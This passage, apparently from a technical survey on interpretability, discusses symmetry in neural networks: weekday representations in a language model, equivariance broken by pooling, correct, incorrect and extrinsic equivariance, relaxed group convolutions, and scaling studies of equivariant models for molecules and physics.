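They also checked whether the model stores anything between two days. The time of day shifted the activations by at most 6 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than two minutes, whereas a move of the same length in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. When the day was uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday,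 her flight leaves", the activations moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it. Continuous properties such as colour may behave differently, since weekdays are discrete.

One experiment by Gupta and colleagues resembles the rotation tests used on image networks. They took tens of thousands of short web page excerpts, each ending in a weekday, and made seven versions of each, one for every day. These versions are the excerpt's orbit under C7. In the plane of the weekday circle, the rest of the text shifted an orbit's seven points together but mostly kept their arrangement and orientation. Subtracting each orbit's average reduced the scatter of the points for a given day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. Changing the day in a sentence therefore has a fairly predictable effect on the activations in this plane, even though it changes what the sentence means.

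## Symmetries that are broken or only approximate

Many symmetries that researchers rely on are imperfect. For example, changing the day in a sentence is only roughly a symmetry of language. This often happens because the architecture breaks a symmetry that its designers meant to build in, the data lacks some of the transformed versions of each input, or the designers assumed a symmetry that the task doesn't have. A researcher who finds that a feature's rotated copy is missing or doesn't respond as expected needs to know which of these happened.

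### How shrinking an image breaks rotation symmetry

Group convolutions treat all quarter-turns alike, but most image networks also contain layers that shrink the feature maps, and these can break the symmetry. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) shows that a one-pixel difference in image size can determine whether they do.

Suppose a layer divides a 5×5 map into 2×2 blocks, starting from the top left, and keeps the largest number in each block. Only two blocks fit across and two down, so the layer never reads the last row or column. Suppose also that the map has a 1 in its top-left corner and zeros everywhere else.

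| Map | Position of the 1 | Layer's output | Output of an equivariant layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Top-left corner | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 0 / 0 0 |
| After a clockwise quarter-turn | Top-right corner | 0 0 / 0 0 | 0 1 / 0 0 |

The rotation moves the 1 into the column that the layer skips. On a 4×4 or 6×6 map, the blocks cover every pixel, so rotating the map just rotates the output.

Suppose a layer moves a block or filter k pixels wide across a map i pixels wide, s pixels at a time. Edixhoven and colleagues prove that the layer respects quarter-turns exactly only if i − k is a multiple of s. When this condition holds, the last block ends at the edge of the map, so the blocks fall in the same places whichever edge the layer starts from. The condition has to hold in every layer. Bökman and Kahl's ResNet50 had the same kind of problem with mirror images.

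Edixhoven and colleagues tested whether a network could exploit the gap by training a small one to tell an image from the same image after a quarter-turn. The network's last step took the maximum over all four orientations, which should have made the task impossible. Its filters were 3 pixels wide and moved 2 pixels at a time. It learned to distinguish the two versions perfectly with a 32×32 image, but could not with a 33×33 image, where 33 − 3 is a multiple of 2.

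Networks can also learn to break the symmetry when the task doesn't require it. When a ResNet-18 with group convolutions was trained on ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide, the equivariance error fell in most of the network but rose in the last stage, ending higher than before training. The paper also reports a similar effect on PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue in which orientation is arbitrary. That result is less certain because the error in the last stage falls according to the text but rises according to the figure's caption.

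The next table compares test accuracy on images in their original orientation with the average over all four orientations. None of the networks was trained on deliberately rotated images.

| Data set and orientation | Exactly equivariant | Approximately equivariant | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 93.41% | 94.80% | 93.20% |
| CIFAR-10, all four | 93.41% | 79.19% | 52.68% |
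| ImageNet, original | 72.55% | 72.48% | 70.00% |
| ImageNet, all four | 72.55% | 60.01% | 48.10% |
| PatchCamelyon, original | 87.40% | 87.52% | 85.35% |
| PatchCamelyon, all four | 87.40% | 86.66% | 82.43% |

The exactly equivariant networks score the same in both rows, as exact equivariance requires. The approximately equivariant networks lose up to 16 percentage points on rotated photographs, but they do slightly better than the exact ones on upright CIFAR-10 images, where orientation is probably a useful clue.

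This fault is easy to miss when inspecting the weights, because the filters still come in four rotated copies even though the activations they produce no longer rotate with the image. If the design is correct, rotating an input and comparing the activations only checks the code for errors. Here the settings in the code break the symmetry, so the test is worth running on every layer.

### Telling a 6 from a 9

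The architecture can also work as intended and still have the wrong symmetry for the task. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) distinguished three cases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues extended them in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) so that one network can have all three for different inputs. Let f(x) be the right answer for an input x from the data, and let g be a transformation that the network respects.

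- The equivariance is correct if gx also occurs in the data and f(gx) = g f(x).
- It is incorrect if gx occurs in the data but f(gx) ≠ g f(x).
- It is extrinsic if gx never occurs in the data.

If a network classifies digits and the symmetry is a half-turn, a 0 is a correct case because it remains a 0. A 6 is an incorrect case because it becomes a 9. A 4 is an extrinsic case because an upside-down 4 is not a digit.

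Incorrect equivariance sets a minimum on the error. An invariant classifier gives every image in an orbit the same label, so its best choice is the most common correct label in that orbit. It then misclassifies every image in the orbit that has a different correct label. The total probability of these misclassified images over all orbits is the lowest error rate that any invariant network can reach, however large it is.

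Suppose all ten digits are equally common, a 9 is exactly an upside-down 6, and a network must give the same answer when an image is turned upside down. The 6s and 9s make up 20% of the data, and the network must get at least half of them wrong, so its error is at least 10%. If 9s made up 15% of the data and 6s only 5%, the network would do best to answer "9" for both, and its minimum error would be 5%.

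Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this on printed digits with a network that was invariant to the eight rotations and reflections of a square. It reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network. It identified only 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s, but roughly matched or beat the ordinary network on the other digits. They suggest that the network slightly exceeded the predicted maximum of 90% because a rotated 9 differs from a 6 in some fonts.

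With handwritten digits, accuracy fell most for 2s, from 98.6% to 91.8%, because a flipped 2 can look like a 5. Errors by class can therefore show which transformation the designers should have left out. Inside the network, if a neuron in an invariant layer appears to separate 6s from 9s, either it is responding to some difference in their shapes or the layer is not truly invariant.

When the output is a number, the minimum squared error is the variance of the right answers within an orbit, averaged over the orbits. The same formula applies to an output that should rotate with the input, after each answer is rotated back. For example, a network that respects quarter-turns might predict which way an object will fall. The right answer is always down, (0, −1), even when the scene is turned clockwise by 90 degrees. Rotating the turned scene's answer back gives (1, 0). If the two orientations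 are equally common, the network's best prediction for the original scene is (0.5, −0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. The network can avoid this error if it receives the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene.

### Transformed copies that never occur

Extrinsic equivariance creates no such minimum, because no label in the data contradicts it. The 2022 paper suggested that it might even help a network learn. Wang, Zhu and colleagues show that it can also do harm, with an example equivalent to this one:

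| Point | Class |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | A |
| (−1, −1, 1) | A |
| (1, −1, −1) | B |
| (−1, 1, −1) | B |

The third coordinate alone separates the classes. If a linear classifier must give the same answer when that coordinate changes sign, it can use only the first two coordinates. No straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the classifier gets at most three of the four points right, even though mirrored points such as (1, 1, −1) never occur.

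The researchers found the same problem with a simulated robot that had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace always had different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred. An ordinary network succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with only 71.5% for a network that respected mirroring, because the latter had to learn the shades to tell left from right.

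Building a symmetry into a network also supplies the kinds of features that researchers find missing from InceptionV1's feature families. If a group convolutional network detects upright dogs in a regular feature field, it also has a detector for upside-down dogs, even if its data contains no upside-down dogs and the network never uses the detector.

### Weights that show which symmetry is broken

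Designers who don't know whether a symmetry holds can let training decide. Wang, Hofgard and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution*, multiply each transformed copy of a filter by its own learned number w(h):

(f ⋆ ψ)(x, h) = Σ_y f(y) w(h) ψ(h⁻¹(y − x))

Here x is a position and h is a rotation or reflection. A fuller version combines several filters. The weights w(h) all start equal, which makes the network exactly equivariant. The researchers prove that training on an input and its target output keeps the network equivariant to every transformation that leaves both unchanged. For example, if a half-turn changes neither, the training error depends in the same way on the weights for any two orientations a half-turn apart, so those two weights receive the same updates.

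They first trained small networks to turn a picture of a square into another shape. The weights behaved as predicted.

| Target shape | Weights for no turn, quarter-turn, half-turn and three-quarter-turn |
|---|---|
| Square | All equal |
| Rectangle | No turn equals half-turn; quarter-turn equals three-quarter-turn |
| Irregular shape | All different |

Splitting the weights into irreducible representations makes the pattern easier to read in larger groups. For the rectangle, weights of 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8 would have a non-zero alternating sum, so the quarter-turn symmetry is broken. The differences between opposite orientations would be zero, so the half-turn symmetry remains.

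The main test used barium titanate, a crystal whose atoms form a cubic pattern at high temperatures, with all 48 rotation and reflection symmetries of a cube. As it cools below about 120°C, the titanium atoms move off centre, and further cooling distorts the crystal again. The researchers trained one network to turn the cubic structure into the first distorted form, and another to turn it into the second. They then looked for transformations whose weights equalled the weight for "no change". They found eight in the first network and four in the second, exactly the symmetries that crystallographers assign to the two forms.

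The correct answer was already known, so this is a good test of the method but not a discovery about the crystal. The method also needs a single target. The titanium atom can move in any of six equivalent directions, and a network trained on all six would tend to predict their average, which leaves the atom in the centre. Wang, Hofgard and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when several outputs are equally likely.

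They also applied it to a simulated turbulent flow between two walls. Physicists expect the walls to give large eddies preferred directions, and small eddies to look statistically the same in every direction. They separated the flow by eddy size and gave each size its own relaxed layer. The differences between the weights for eight rotations shrank towards zero as the eddies became smaller. In another network, with a separate weight for every position, the weights varied most near the walls. In a third experiment, the weights for forward and reversed time stayed equal for a frictionless pendulum but separated when the researchers added friction.

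Unequal weights can come from the sample as well as the physics. For instance, the weights near the two walls were not perfectly symmetric, which the researchers attribute to a simulation too short to cover all the possible flows. Before concluding that a physical law lacks a symmetry, a researcher would need to check whether the weights move closer together with more data. The designers also have to choose the largest possible symmetry group in advance, so the method can't find a symmetry outside it.

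### Whether to build symmetry in

Equivariant layers are often complicated and slow, and some designers of large scientific models now leave them out. The best-known case is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 model for predicting the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. It relies on data augmentation instead of the built-in equivariance used in AlphaFold 2. Santos-Escriche and colleagues report that several molecular models have since taken the same approach, including Zatom-1 and TABASCO.

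*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this choice on simulated collisions between solid objects. A network had to predict the objects' next positions from their shapes and their positions at two earlier moments. The researchers compared an ordinary Transformer with a similar one that respects rotations, shifts and reflections, and supplied the direction of gravity as an input. They varied the training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

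For compute C, the lowest losses followed these curves:

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268 equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant Transformer's loss was about half the ordinary Transformer's throughout the range. The exponents are similar enough that the difference could be due to chance. At the ordinary Transformer's rate of improvement, halving its loss takes about 13 times as much compute (2^(1/0.268)). However, Brehmer and colleagues counted idealised operations. Real training times for the same count could differ by a factor of ten, and the equivariant software used the hardware less efficiently, so much of the advantage could disappear in practice.

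The equivariant Transformer also learned more from a small data set, but the ordinary Transformer matched it when trained with augmentation for thousands of passes through the data. The study covered one task, and its largest runs used about a millionth as much compute as the largest language models of the time.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025), the advantage of equivariant networks grows with scale. The networks were trained on up to 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Each tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by about 28% for a network without built-in rotation symmetry and by about 60% for the best equivariant one. Penalising the ordinary network for treating rotated molecules differently did not make its loss fall faster as compute increased.

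These networks differed in more than symmetry. For example, some combined information about more atoms at a time. The best design also improved faster when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave it irreducible features of higher order, although it already respected rotations. Part of the advantage may therefore come from richer features. The penalty's failure is not conclusive either, because they tried only one simple kind. In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) instead trained a Transformer's internal activations to respond to rotation in a regular way. Their model, TransIP, performed about as well as leading equivariant models and 40–60% better than one that used augmentation.

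### The price of exact symmetry

A designer can also make any existing model symmetric by running it on transformed copies of an input and averaging the results. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, calculate how many copies this takes. Exact symmetry generally requires one copy for each transformation in the symmetry group G, while approximate symmetry requires a number proportional to log|G|/ε, where |G| is the size of the group and ε is the fraction of the squared asymmetry that may remain.

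Quarter-turns show why removing a model's asymmetry exactly can require averaging over every rotated copy of an image. Suppose a model outputs u, r, d and l for the four orientations of an image. Averaging each output with the one for the opposite orientation replaces u and d by (u + d)/2, and r and l by (r + l)/2. This removes the differences u − d and r − l but leaves the alternating sum u − r + d − l unchanged. Two copies are therefore enough only if the alternating sum is always zero. Otherwise, removing every part of the asymmetry takes all four copies with equal weights. Averaging over a random selection of copies shrinks every part but removes none completely.

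The guaranteed saving is large only for large groups. Ten points can be put in about 3.6 million orders, but with the constant from Tahmasebi and Weber's proof, about 400 copies are enough to reduce the average squared asymmetry to a tenth. For 100 rotations, the same formula gives 123 copies, more than the whole group. Their illustration with 100 rotations looks nearly symmetric after only five, so random averaging can work much better than the proof guarantees.

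The theorem applies to averaging a finished model, so it doesn't show that exactly equivariant architectures need a lot of computation. A network that uses only the distances between points is invariant to every rotation without averaging. The theorem also doesn't show how many rotated copies a network needs in training, which Tahmasebi and Weber leave to future work. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) gives a less encouraging estimate for training. With random rotations, the error falls as one over the square root of the number of copies, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many copies.

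Mirror symmetry takes much less computation to handle, since it needs only one extra copy of each structure, as *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) points out. The same paper notes that averaging a finished model's predictions over a grid of rotations is a fairly easy way to make them more symmetric. This averaging leaves the hidden layers unchanged, so it creates no new rotated features for an interpreter to find.

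### What an interpreter has to check in 2026

Models with built-in rotation symmetry and models that learn it are both still used to simulate atoms. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* tested 64 models for physical consistency, and those with built-in rotation symmetry took most of the top places. The models that learn the symmetry scored near zero on equivariance, partly because the scale is strict. The score is exp(−d/0.001), where d is the deviation from exact symmetry, so a deviation of only 0.005 scores 0.007. A simulation may tolerate such an error, and the paper does not argue for abandoning any type of model.

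Even a small symmetry error makes a network harder to interpret than the size of the error suggests, because a researcher who has described one feature can no longer assume that the description applies to its transformed copies. A network that has learned the symmetry may contain those copies, mix them across neurons, or use another method, such as the landmarks in Santos-Escriche and colleagues' Transformers. Its accuracy on rotated inputs doesn't show which of these it does, so the researcher has to measure each layer and test each proposed copy separately.

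Many models fall between the two kinds because their designers built in rotations but not reflections. The 64-model comparison tested this with a crystal whose mirror symmetry means a certain sideways stress must be zero. One model, DPA-4-Pro, scored 0.99 for rotations but only 0.04 on the mirror test. If a model wrongly predicts this stress, the crystal can gradually tilt out of shape in a long simulation. Averaging the predictions for the crystal and its mirror image removes the error but doubles the computation. A researcher studying DPA-4-Pro could rely on its response to rotation but would have to test any claim about mirrored features.
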